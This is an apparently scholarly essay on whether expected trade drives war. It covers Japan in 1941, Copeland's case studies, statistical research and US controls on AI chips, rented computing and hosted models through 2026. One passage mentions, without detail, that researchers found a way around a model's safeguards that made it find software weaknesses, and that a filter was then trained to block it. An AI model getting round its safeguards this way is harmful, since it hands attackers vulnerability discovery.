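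Shea's other objection is that, on Copeland's own account, war was coming whether or not Japan got its oil. Japan attacked the United States when it was denied the oil, but if it had received the oil it would have attacked the Soviet Union, and the United States would probably have mobilised against it. Copeland agrees that Japan was determined to go either north or south. He says he is explaining why it fought the Americans, because that is the question historians argue about. This is a large concession, because it means that expectations about trade may have determined whom Japan fought without much changing how likely it was to go to war.

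### Domestic politics and Japan's status

Benjamin Fordham looks further back, at how Japan's leaders came to be in office. Copeland found little evidence that these leaders discussed domestic pressure when they decided on war. Fordham replies that they would not have needed to if more conciliatory leaders had already lost power, and in Japan assassination was one way of removing them. The leaders who remained cared so much about Japan's standing as a great power that they were willing to start a war many of them expected to lose. Fordham suggests that a different group might have decided otherwise.

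Copeland replies that opinion was still divided in 1941, that those who wanted a deal prevailed through all three rounds of talks, and that military hotheads never took over the state. Morton's narrative partly supports him. Nagano at first advised a settlement, and Tojo's cabinet made new offers. But the government set a limit on what it would concede. Konoe lost office over withdrawing troops from China, and Morton says the military leaders would never have accepted a complete withdrawal. The selection that Fordham describes could have set this limit long before 1941. Copeland himself counts the war that Japan began in China in 1937 as a case for the liberal school and its domestic explanations. That war was at the root of Japan's quarrel with the United States.

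Morton weighs the causes differently from Copeland. He considers the shortage of oil "the key to Japan's military situation", but he attributes the decision to a broader conviction that the United States meant to reduce Japan to secondary importance. Both the embargo and American policy in China had strengthened that conviction. Donovan quotes a briefing paper for the September conference that predicted that if Japan gave way on one point, the Americans would then demand "tens and hundreds of concessions". Leaders who believed this would have expected little from an agreement that restored the oil supply.

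Morton also doubts that Japan needed to attack the United States. The oil was in Dutch territory, and a poll in February 1941 found that only 39 per cent of Americans would risk war to keep Japan out of the East Indies and Singapore. Japan's leaders considered a war against the Dutch alone, or the Dutch and the British. They rejected this because they believed the Americans would join in, and because American forces in the Philippines could have attacked the tankers bringing the oil home.

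### Supply, stocks and third parties

An embargo gives the supplier leverage only while the buyer believes it can meet the supplier's terms and that doing so will bring the goods back. In the summer of 1941 the embargo had some of the desired effect, as the head of Japan's naval staff was ready to give up the German alliance. By November hardly anyone in Tokyo expected an acceptable deal. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record, as reported in the Star-Advertiser, thinks American economic warfare made sense only as a way to weaken Japan before an inevitable war. It also matters who controls the supply from day to day. Roosevelt ordered a freeze with exceptions, but his officials enforced one without any, and Japan's planners had to judge American policy by how much oil arrived.

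A reserve gives a dependent state time to negotiate, but the state must keep enough to last until it can secure another supply. Japan had enough oil for eighteen months to two years but spent four months on diplomacy, because a war to seize new supplies would draw on the reserve and the captured wells would take time to produce. If Japan could have bought or made a substitute, its leaders could have kept negotiating until the reserve was much lower.

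Third countries can also stand in the way of restoring a supply. China and Britain objected to a temporary agreement, and the Soviet Union had much to fear from a Japan well supplied with oil. A Japanese promise to keep the peace with the United States would not have removed any of these objections. A supplier in Roosevelt's position has to consider that secure trade might keep the peace with the buyer but help the buyer fight a war elsewhere.

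## How well the theory fits the rest of the historical record

Japan in 1941 is one of forty cases in Copeland's 2015 book. The cases date from 1790 to 1991 and include nearly every great-power crisis or war he considers important, along with a few sudden ends to long rivalries. For each case, he asked whether trade and investment played any role and, if so, which theory best explains the leaders' decisions.

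Copeland found that economic interdependence mattered in thirty of the forty cases. The other ten include the French Revolutionary Wars and the wars of Italian unification, which most historians attribute to ideology or domestic politics. Copeland accepted their view and dealt with these cases briefly. In the thirty, he compared his own theory with liberalism and with what he calls economic realism, the view that dependent states assume the worst about their suppliers and seize what they need when they get a good chance. He gives the results as percentages in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues. The table adds the number of cases each percentage implies.

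| Theory | Cases it helps to explain | Share of all 40 | Share of the 30 involving interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade expectations theory | 26 | 65% | 87% |
| Economic realism | 11 | 28% | 37% |
| Liberalism | 3 | 7% | 10% |

The counts add up to more than thirty because Copeland lets several theories explain different parts of the same case. Benjamin Fordham quotes the theory's success rate as 86.7 per cent, but that figure leaves out the ten cases in which Copeland thought trade played no real part.

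Fordham doubts that one person can judge so many cases. He says Copeland deals with the European wars of 1792 to 1801 using only two citations to other political scientists, never defines a great power, and counts China as one in the Opium War but not in the Korean War. Copeland replies that the two wars between China and Japan on his list both count against his theory, so dropping them would raise its score (to 26 out of 38, or 68 per cent). He also treated the Napoleonic Wars as a single case to avoid overstating his theory's successes. But eleven of the forty cases come from the Cold War, and crises within one rivalry are not fully independent tests. The count would be more convincing if other scholars had reached it separately from the same documents.

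### Germany before 1914 and the détente of the 1970s

Copeland uses these two cases to show that current trade is a poor guide to the risk of war. He argues that Germany's leaders chose war because they feared losing their trade, even though many groups at home wanted to avoid conflict. Fearon, however, attributes German thinking to Russia's growing army, and under Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model the cause would be a growing need for imports that Britain could blockade. A document in which a German leader worries about decline fits all three explanations. Only documents that link the decline to expected trade barriers favour Copeland's, so his conclusion depends on how much weight those documents deserve.

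Détente between the United States and the Soviet Union tests the theory in the other direction, because relations improved with the prospect of trade and worsened once Congress obstructed it. The case is useful because expectations changed within about two years, while geography, ideology and the nuclear balance stayed much the same. But other conditions also changed, as the two countries backed opposite sides in the 1973 Middle East war and Nixon resigned the next year. Losing the prospect of trade also led only to renewed rivalry, so the case supports Copeland's claim about tension better than his claim about war.

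### The peaceful years that the cases leave out

A list of crises and wars is poorly suited to finding wars that trade prevented. Fordham's example is the United States and Britain, two major trading powers that had little military conflict after they settled their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. Because there was so little conflict, the period is not among the forty cases. If trade helped to keep that peace, Copeland's method does not count it as evidence for liberalism. Morelli and Sonno make the same objection and conclude that the case studies are biased against the liberal theory.

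Gartzke thinks the bias starts earlier, in the choice of which states to study. Trade may stop two countries from ever becoming rivals, which would leave Copeland no crisis between them to examine. Economic size helps make a state a great power and increasingly depends on trade, so studying only great powers already selects states partly by how much they trade.

Copeland knew of the problem and tried to address it by also studying the years before each crisis. He looked at whether war planning and tension rose as leaders grew more pessimistic about trade and fell as they grew more hopeful. He also added some marginal cases that did not support his theory, such as the Belgian crisis of 1830. Studying the earlier years helps show that expectations and hostility moved together within a case. But as Fordham points out, nearly all of those years led up to a crisis. The method therefore cannot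 show how often leaders expected to lose their trade and no crisis followed.

A government that wants to know how dangerous it is to cut off a rival needs to know how often the expectation of a cut-off has led to a crisis or war. We cannot calculate that rate from Copeland's forty cases. Suppose that over two centuries the leaders of dependent great powers expected a cut-off 30 times, and that 26 of these occasions ended in a crisis or war. The rate would be 87 per cent. If they had expected one 300 times, with the same 26 ending in a crisis or war, the rate would be 9 per cent, but Copeland's table would look identical.

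### What the statistics show

Statistical studies can include the peaceful years. Most use data on every pair of countries in every year to test whether pairs that trade more fight less. Wars alone are too rare for this to work well. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) counts fewer than 150 wars between states since 1815, using the standard threshold of 1,000 military deaths. Researchers therefore usually study militarised disputes, which also include threats, shows of force and small clashes. A result about such disputes may not hold for a war between great powers.

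John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that interdependence was associated with fewer disputes, contrary to Barbieri's finding that it was associated with more. Morelli and Sonno trace much of the disagreement to how these scholars measured dependence. Oneal and Russett divided a country's trade with its partner by the country's GDP, while Barbieri divided it by the country's total trade. If a country's foreign trade is only 5 per cent of its GDP, but 60 per cent of that trade is with one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 0.03 on Oneal and Russett's measure and 0.6 on Barbieri's. Barbieri also found that disputes were less likely when two countries depended on each other more equally, which fits Copeland's concern with lopsided trade better than either side's main finding does.

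Thoenig thinks flaws in both sides' early studies could have distorted their results. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and have more to quarrel about, so a researcher who simply compares pairs of countries may attribute the effects of a shared border to trade. Conflict also reduces trade. Thoenig cites an estimate, covering 1870 to 1997, that trade between countries at war with each other fell by 85 per cent. Governments may also cut trade because they foresee a conflict, as the United States did when it discouraged Western merchants from dealing with the Soviet Union. This complicates Copeland's argument, because leaders who expect a war have good reason to expect less trade, and a researcher could easily mistake that pessimism for a cause of the war.

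Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig dealt with some of these problems in a 2008 study of disputes between 1950 and 2000. They used trade figures from four years earlier and controlled for many other influences on both trade and conflict. They also separated two countries' trade with each other from their trade with everyone else. More trade between the two made a dispute less likely, and more trade with the rest of the world made one more likely. A country with many other suppliers loses less by fighting one of them. According to Thoenig, later studies with different data and methods have confirmed this, including one by Håvard Hegre and co-authors that jointly estimated how trade and conflict affect each other.

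Morelli and Sonno combined the two kinds of trade into one number, the share of a pair's total imports that the two countries buy from each other. They repeated the 2008 analysis on almost 220,000 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year. Pairs with a higher share had fewer disputes, though the effect weakened with distance. They concluded that the liberal theory deserves more credit than Copeland's cases suggest.

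Morelli and Sonno also looked for an indirect sign of fear, reasoning that a state at a disadvantage has more reason to want to change the peaceful order, and that its rival knows this. One measure of disadvantage was how much the two countries differed in their use of foreign inputs to make their exports. Where the difference was small, mutual dependence clearly went with fewer disputes. Where it was large, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant, and having oil near the border on only one side strongly raised the risk of disputes. Morelli and Sonno see this as support for Copeland's intuition, but they call the analysis preliminary. Given the margins of error, the difference between the two estimates of dependence's effect could be due to chance.

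### Work since 2020

Most of these studies treat a million dollars of shoes and a million dollars of machine tools as the same amount of trade. Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, asks what happens when trade makes one side stronger. The economic disruption from a conflict is temporary, so a state that trade has strengthened may accept a few bad years for lasting political or territorial gains. Zeng used network analysis to build a new measure of how trade adds to a state's power. More trade between two countries can promote peace when it has little effect on their relative power, but this benefit can disappear as the weaker state becomes better able to exploit its gains. Zeng's test therefore supports a realist worry about the buyer's future strength, which is different from Copeland's worry about the buyer's future supplies.

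In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) built a model of trade and diplomacy and fitted it to American and Chinese trade between 1995 and 2020. In the model, two governments have a dispute they could settle if the one with more to lose from war made a concession. Neither knows exactly how much the other has to lose, and each has a reason to understate its own losses. If both understate them too much, the talks fail and war follows. War is therefore less likely when the two countries' combined losses would be larger.

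They estimate that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth about 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace, and that these concessions had vanished by 2015 as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods. Higher American tariffs on China would win back some bargaining power but make war more likely, because both countries would have less to lose. In the model, the best tariff for the United States is 13 per cent if the risk of war is ignored. Counting that risk lowers it to 8 per cent, unless the chance of settling disputes peacefully is already below about 60 per cent.

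These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and Mayer and colleagues do not test them against actual wars. A simpler version of the model in Thoenig's survey put the chance that Russia and Ukraine would settle a dispute without a major war at 94 per cent in 2018. Russia invaded four years later. One war cannot refute a 94 per cent estimate, but the invasion is a reminder that the model leaves out leaders' non-economic aims in going to war.

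Copeland would agree with Mayer and colleagues that cutting trade with China is risky, but he would attribute the risk to fear of being cut off, which leads nobody to war in their model. The two accounts would differ most once the countries had finished separating and the dependent one had found other supplies. In their model the danger would remain, since both countries would still have less to lose. In Copeland's theory the danger should be greatest during the separation, and a state that had fully replaced the lost trade would have little to fear from the supplier.

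### Measuring what leaders expect

Neither the older statistics nor the new models include leaders' expectations. Patrick Shea makes this point in the roundtable and says a statistical test of Copeland's theory would need a measure of expected trade. According to the abstract of *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Jack Snyder admires the book's historical research but thinks it leaves open how to test the theory further.

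Copeland answers that some published measures can stand in for expectations. One is tariffs, which Patrick McDonald has studied. A state that faces high tariffs will probably be pessimistic about future trade, and McDonald found that countries with low trade barriers and few state-owned firms were less likely to fight. But McDonald explains this without relying on expectations. He argues that governments with little property of their own lack the money for war, and that private businesses oppose it. Tariffs also reflect current policy, which leaders may expect to change.

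*Trade War and Peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the tariffs that exporters expect can be from the tariffs in force. The researchers inferred Chinese exporters' expectations of American tariffs from their behavior. A firm has to spend money to enter the American market, so its decision depends on the tariffs it expects over several years. If new tariffs look temporary, sales drop at once and then level off, but if they look permanent, sales keep falling because firms stop investing in the market. The researchers compared these patterns with American import records for thousands of products between 2014 and 2024.

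In 2019, early in the trade war, exporters saw an estimated 73 per cent chance that the new tariffs would be gone within a year. By 2024 the estimate was 26 per cent. Average tariffs rose by 17 percentage points during Donald Trump's first term, yet the average tariff that exporters expected over the long run fell by about 5 points. Exporters thought the trade war would be short, and they no longer feared that the United States would put China on its much higher tariff schedule for countries without normal trade relations. Under Joe Biden the average tariff did not change, but the expected tariff rose by 3 points. Current tariffs were therefore a poor measure of expectations under both presidents.

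Part of this result comes from an assumption. Alessandria and colleagues set the chance of a move to the higher schedule at zero once the trade war began, because sales of the products that schedule would have hit hardest started to grow. They also assume that exporters never foresaw the yearly changes in these probabilities. They measure firms' expectations, which may not match the Chinese government's, and do not examine whether changing expectations affected the risk of conflict.

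Peterson and Rudloff (2015), in *Preferential Trade Agreements and Trade Expectations Theory*, did include a measure of expectations in a test of conflict. Trade agreements often take effect some time after they are signed. In the meantime, governments can expect more trade but do not yet have it, so any calming effect is more likely to come from the expectation. In data from 1957 to 2000, countries with agreements signed but not yet in force were less likely to come into military conflict. Agreements already in force had no significant effect once Peterson and Rudloff controlled for other influences on peace.

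This is the most direct statistical support for Copeland's idea. But governments tend to sign trade agreements with countries they already trust, so the agreements may partly reflect good relations that would have kept the peace anyway.

Trade agreements can also worry the countries they leave out. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery (2011), in *War, Trade, and Distrust*, argue that these agreements exclude some states and create unequal relationships among members, both of which could make conflict worse. Peterson (2015), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, argues that conflict between two countries becomes more likely when one makes an exclusive deal with a third and the other's exports fall as a result. A promise that raises one country's trade expectations can therefore lower another's.

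### Applying the record to a new technology

If a government used this research to judge a cut-off of AI, the usual measures would barely capture the trade in question. By Thoenig's figures, American goods made up only about 1.1 per cent of Chinese spending on tradable goods in 2018. His model puts the cost to China of a major war with the United States at 7.9 per cent of its consumption, but it assumes that war damage alone would cut productivity by 8 per cent, so in the model trade adds nothing on balance to China's reasons for avoiding war. The model values imports by what buyers spend on them, so it would treat the loss of advanced chips like the loss of any other goods of the same price. Copeland's case studies are better suited to a critical good, as the Japanese case shows, but they can't be used to estimate how often losing one leads to war.

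The statistical results also come mostly from countries unlike the United States and China. Disputes are concentrated among countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, and few of these are great powers. Copeland's cases do involve great powers, and the eleven from the Cold War involve a nuclear-armed rivalry. None of those eleven ended in a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If the danger of nuclear war kept those crises from escalating, a lagging state that loses hope of getting AI might respond with a crisis or an arms build-up, as the Soviet Union did, rather than an attack like Japan's.

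Given Zeng's result, AI access might do less for peace than the same value of ordinary trade, because advanced chips could strengthen the buyer. This might be true even if everyone expected the access to last.

Japan's case is also hard to apply to AI because its planners knew roughly what oil was worth to them, since they could count how much the fleet burned in an hour. A government that loses access to AI has to guess both how valuable the technology will become and whether the supply will return. Two governments with the same view of the supplier could therefore reach different decisions about war because they disagreed about the technology's future value.

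Researchers might be able to estimate expectations about access to AI the way Alessandria and colleagues did for tariffs. A company that expects to keep buying foreign chips has little reason to pay for a worse domestic substitute, while one that expects a cut-off will start paying for one early. Its spending would therefore be some evidence of the access it expects. Government subsidies and orders to buy domestic chips would distort the measure, though, because they could lead a company to switch suppliers whatever it expected the foreign supplier to do.

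## The forms of AI access, and how they have been cut off since 2022

The forms of AI access, from chips to finished products, run out at different speeds when a supplier cuts them off. What the buyer still has afterwards matters most for the theory. Some forms leave a stock that the buyer can keep using, while others are services that end as soon as the supplier stops providing them.

### What the buyer receives and what it keeps

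AI companies use chips to train models and then to run them for users. Training means adjusting a model's weights by running huge amounts of data through the chips. A company that owns advanced chips can do both for as long as the chips work, usually several years. The American government can stop the next shipment overnight, but the chips already installed keep working, so their owner falls behind only as others install newer ones.

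This assumes that nobody can switch the chips off remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, over fears that someone could track or shut down the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia said its chips had no such features. Owning a chip with a remote off switch would be closer to renting it, even if it sat in the buyer's own building. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips. Tracking a chip doesn't require the ability to control it, but a Chinese buyer might reasonably wonder whether control would come next.

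A customer who rents computing uses chips in somebody else's data centre. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one. Three parties can end the arrangement: the operator, the country where the data centre stands, and the United States, which can refuse to sell chips to operators whose customers it objects to. The customer keeps whatever it has computed. If it trained a model on the rented chips, it has the weights and can still run them at home after losing access, though its next model will be delayed.

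With a hosted model, the user sends requests over the internet and gets back answers. The company running the model can cut off access within minutes, and its government can order it to. The user keeps only the answers it has already received, but developers can use a more capable model's answers to train a new one, a technique called distillation. The new model keeps some of the original's ability after access ends, which is one reason American companies try to prevent distillation.

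Model weights that a user has downloaded are the hardest form of access to take back, because the supplier can only withhold the next version. But a state with weights and too few chips to run them would still depend on somebody else for computing. The American government now does little to restrict this form. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but according to a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration declined to enforce it and removed the control on weights in November 2026. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that under guidelines from August 2026, makers of the most capable closed American models are to submit them for government testing before release,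 but American companies that publish their weights need not.

Finished products are harder to classify. If an American company used AI to design a medicine, sold it in China and then stopped the sales, Chinese hospitals would keep the doses they had, and patients who had recovered would stay well. Chinese chemists could probably copy a simple drug, often with help from its published patent, although a complicated one might take them years. Even then, China would have no means of designing the next medicine. A state that received only products would share in the benefits of AI while learning little about how to produce them.

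### How AI access compares with oil

An oil reserve shrinks as its owner uses it, as Japan's did. Chips are not used up this way, but they fall behind newer ones. The table compares a two-year oil reserve with a set of chips and with a hosted model. For illustration, it assumes that the leading state doubles its computing power every year after the cut-off, that the lagging state adds none, and that no chips break.

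| Time since the cut-off | Oil left | Chips still working | Computing power relative to the leading state (start = 100) | Use of the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100 | None |
| 6 months | 75% | 100% | 71 | None |
| 1 year | 50% | 100% | 50 | None |
| 2 years | 0% | 100% | 25 | None |

A state that cares about what it can still do would much rather lose its supply of chips than its supply of oil. If its leaders care mainly about their position relative to the supplier, as Copeland assumes, the chips it already has lose half their value in the first year. Either way, a state that holds chips has time to negotiate or to develop its own, while a state that relies on a hosted model has only as much time as the supplier's warning gives it.

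Hosted models can be easier to replace than oil because a user can sometimes switch to another model in a day. The harm from a cut-off therefore depends on how far the supplier's model is ahead of the next best one. Users lose little if a domestic model is almost as good, but a large lead would leave them with no good replacement.

The harm from losing access also depends on what the user has built around the service. A company that uses a foreign model to draft letters can manage without it, but one that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work cannot easily go back. This cost of adjustment grows with time.

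### Chip sales to China, 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover those chips, and in December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since 2022, though with "fits and starts".

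The January 2025 rule that covered model weights would also have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, with countries in different tiers. After protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It formally withdrew the rule eighteen months later. In the meantime, buyers outside China were unsure which parts still applied.

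The administration was changing its policy towards China at the same time. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences. In October Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, where the two sides agreed a trade truce that eased China's controls on rare earths. Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States.

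The Commerce Department put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. Under this rule, it reviews applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to conditions on security and supply, so officials can approve one order and refuse the next without changing any rule. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported in November that documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. These sales are the largest loosening in the record, and any chips that arrive will stay in China if the policy changes again.

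### Hosted models, and the order of June 2026

American companies had already begun to close their models to Chinese users, which they could do without a new law. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block their access to its models from 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred companies majority-owned by firms in China or other countries it does not serve, even if they were based elsewhere.

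Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners, for defending computer systems. Three days later, the American government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A foreign company that had moved its work to Fable 5 on the day of its release would have lost access after three days, without notice.

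The dispute concerned Fable 5's safeguards, not China. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around them that made the model identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same weaknesses when it tested them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere.

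The nineteen-day cut-off did little lasting harm, and Chinese companies were already mostly shut out of Anthropic's models, so the order matters more as a precedent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to entities vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

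By October the administration had a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare), Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign government that wanted to rely on American models could not have looked up the rules under which it might lose access.

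### The rule on rented computing

Chinese companies had been getting around the limits on buying chips by renting them abroad. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, moved to close this route. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the seller knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company based in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries of such companies.

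Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the American government's measure of a chip's speed. That is about 760 H200 chips by Nvidia's published figures, but developers train their largest models on tens of thousands. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work among them. An operator that bought its chips to serve other customers also needs a licence if it later offers that much computing to Chinese customers.

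Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will consider applications case by case, and the licence requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The administration also left foreign factories fewer ways to make advanced chips for designers from restricted countries. This affects substitutes for American chips too, since a Chinese company that lost its rented Nvidia chips might otherwise have had its own designs made abroad.

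The rule could also raise legal questions about past deals. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman who introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, had told Congress that the existing controls did not cover it. Customers who thought they were renting lawfully may now have to argue that they were.

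Tang notes that the administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. The timing suggests that a summit can settle little. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing limits through third countries.

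The subject was also in the news because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The executive had once led Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia later reinstated Huang.

### What the cut-offs are doing to Chinese companies

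The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training chips and gives priority to overseas providers, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

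The other developer, Z.AI, missed its planned November release date for its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which had become more effective. Z.AI had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the model into 2027.

Z.AI did release a different model that month, built on an existing one about a quarter of the planned flagship's size. Z.AI says a new design lets the model perform as well as models several times as large. If so, better design can make up for some of the lost computing power.

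The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and Chinese developers' American rivals are both clamping down on methods the developers had long relied on. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, so some operators do not expect to keep their Chinese customers.

Moonshot's expectation shows the difference between a service and a stock fairly well. If it loses the chips it rents, it will still have its existing models, and it expects to go on making new ones. Its work would not stop in February, but each major model would take twice as long to make. Because competitors release new models every few months, that is a serious loss, and it would grow with each release.

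### Congress and the next round of controls

Congress may soon limit what the president can offer China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December that sponsors needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months. The administration could continue to approve sales of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case.

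Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes the chip provisions would have to reject the whole bill or bargain over them, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests he may have no choice but to bargain. Before the scandal reached its height, White House officials were already involved. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that they gave congressional staff feedback on the proposed controls in late October.

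Congress could undo a president's promise, as with Nixon's offer of trade to the Soviet Union. Even if the Chinese government believed everything Trump said about chips in October 2025, it had reason to doubt that the sales would last. The United States already bars the sale of Blackwell chips to China, so a congressional ban would only remove a concession that Trump might have made next.

### What Chinese officials and companies expect

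Chinese leaders do not publish an estimate of how likely American supplies are to last, so any estimate has to be based on their public statements and actions. In April 2025 Xi told a meeting of the Communist Party's senior leaders that China should master high-end chips and basic software and build AI systems under its own control. When American legislators moved to put chip measures into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Both statements fit a government that expects to lose its access. But a government confident of its supplies might also want its own chip industry, and any government would complain about restrictions on its companies.

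Chinese officials have also refused some access. In September 2025, two months after the regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, it reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Refusing chips that are on sale looks like state Y's choice not to specialise when it doubts its supplier. But refusing them also protects Chinese chipmakers from a stronger competitor, and the security worry may have been sincere, so officials' confidence in their supplier cannot be inferred from the refusal.

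Chinese companies have been less cautious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Yet Moonshot kept renting most of what it needed from abroad until the rules changed. It may have expected the access to last, or it may have known the risk but had no equally good option at home.

A company and its government can also reasonably accept different levels of risk from the same supply. If Moonshot loses access to the chips it rents, it is set back a year or so and perhaps loses its place in the market. Its government has to consider what would happen if all its companies relied on rented chips and lost them, and if the armed forces had come to depend on what those companies produced.

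## How assured AI access could lower a lagging state's reason to attack

A promise of AI access can prevent a war only if the lagging state would otherwise have some reason to start one. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which a race to AGI might lead to an attack. They concluded that a war over AGI is unlikely and would more probably be started by a state protecting its own monopoly.

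### How strong the motive is

Burdette and Demelash later retitled their paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

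A lagging state is most likely to attack when its leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect those advantages to come quickly and last. It is less likely to attack if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, since it can then hope to catch up. Access could reduce the expected shift in power and make conflict seem less inevitable. It would also give the state more to lose by attacking, because an attack would end its supply of AI. But access would not make the leading state's data centres harder to hit.

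Nuclear weapons discourage an attack far more than the prospect of losing AI access would. James Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem is central to the theory of preventive war, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear forces.

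To escape retaliation, the state with AGI would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. A missile shield would have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course at random, and the rival could smuggle in bombs by other routes. He makes an exception for an AGI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful.

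He uses North Korea to show how little economic size matters against nuclear weapons. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it stop building weapons.

A lagging state has less reason to attack if both states have nuclear weapons, because it has less to fear from its rival's AGI and attacking a nuclear power could bring disaster. Fearon still sees some danger. AGI might help a state seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, and two nuclear powers could still fight over something they both care about intensely, such as Taiwan.

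In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have the same reason to attack as one that was right. Mueller is not sure that China's leaders see such a reason now. They might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they can, and put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy work they hoped to learn from.

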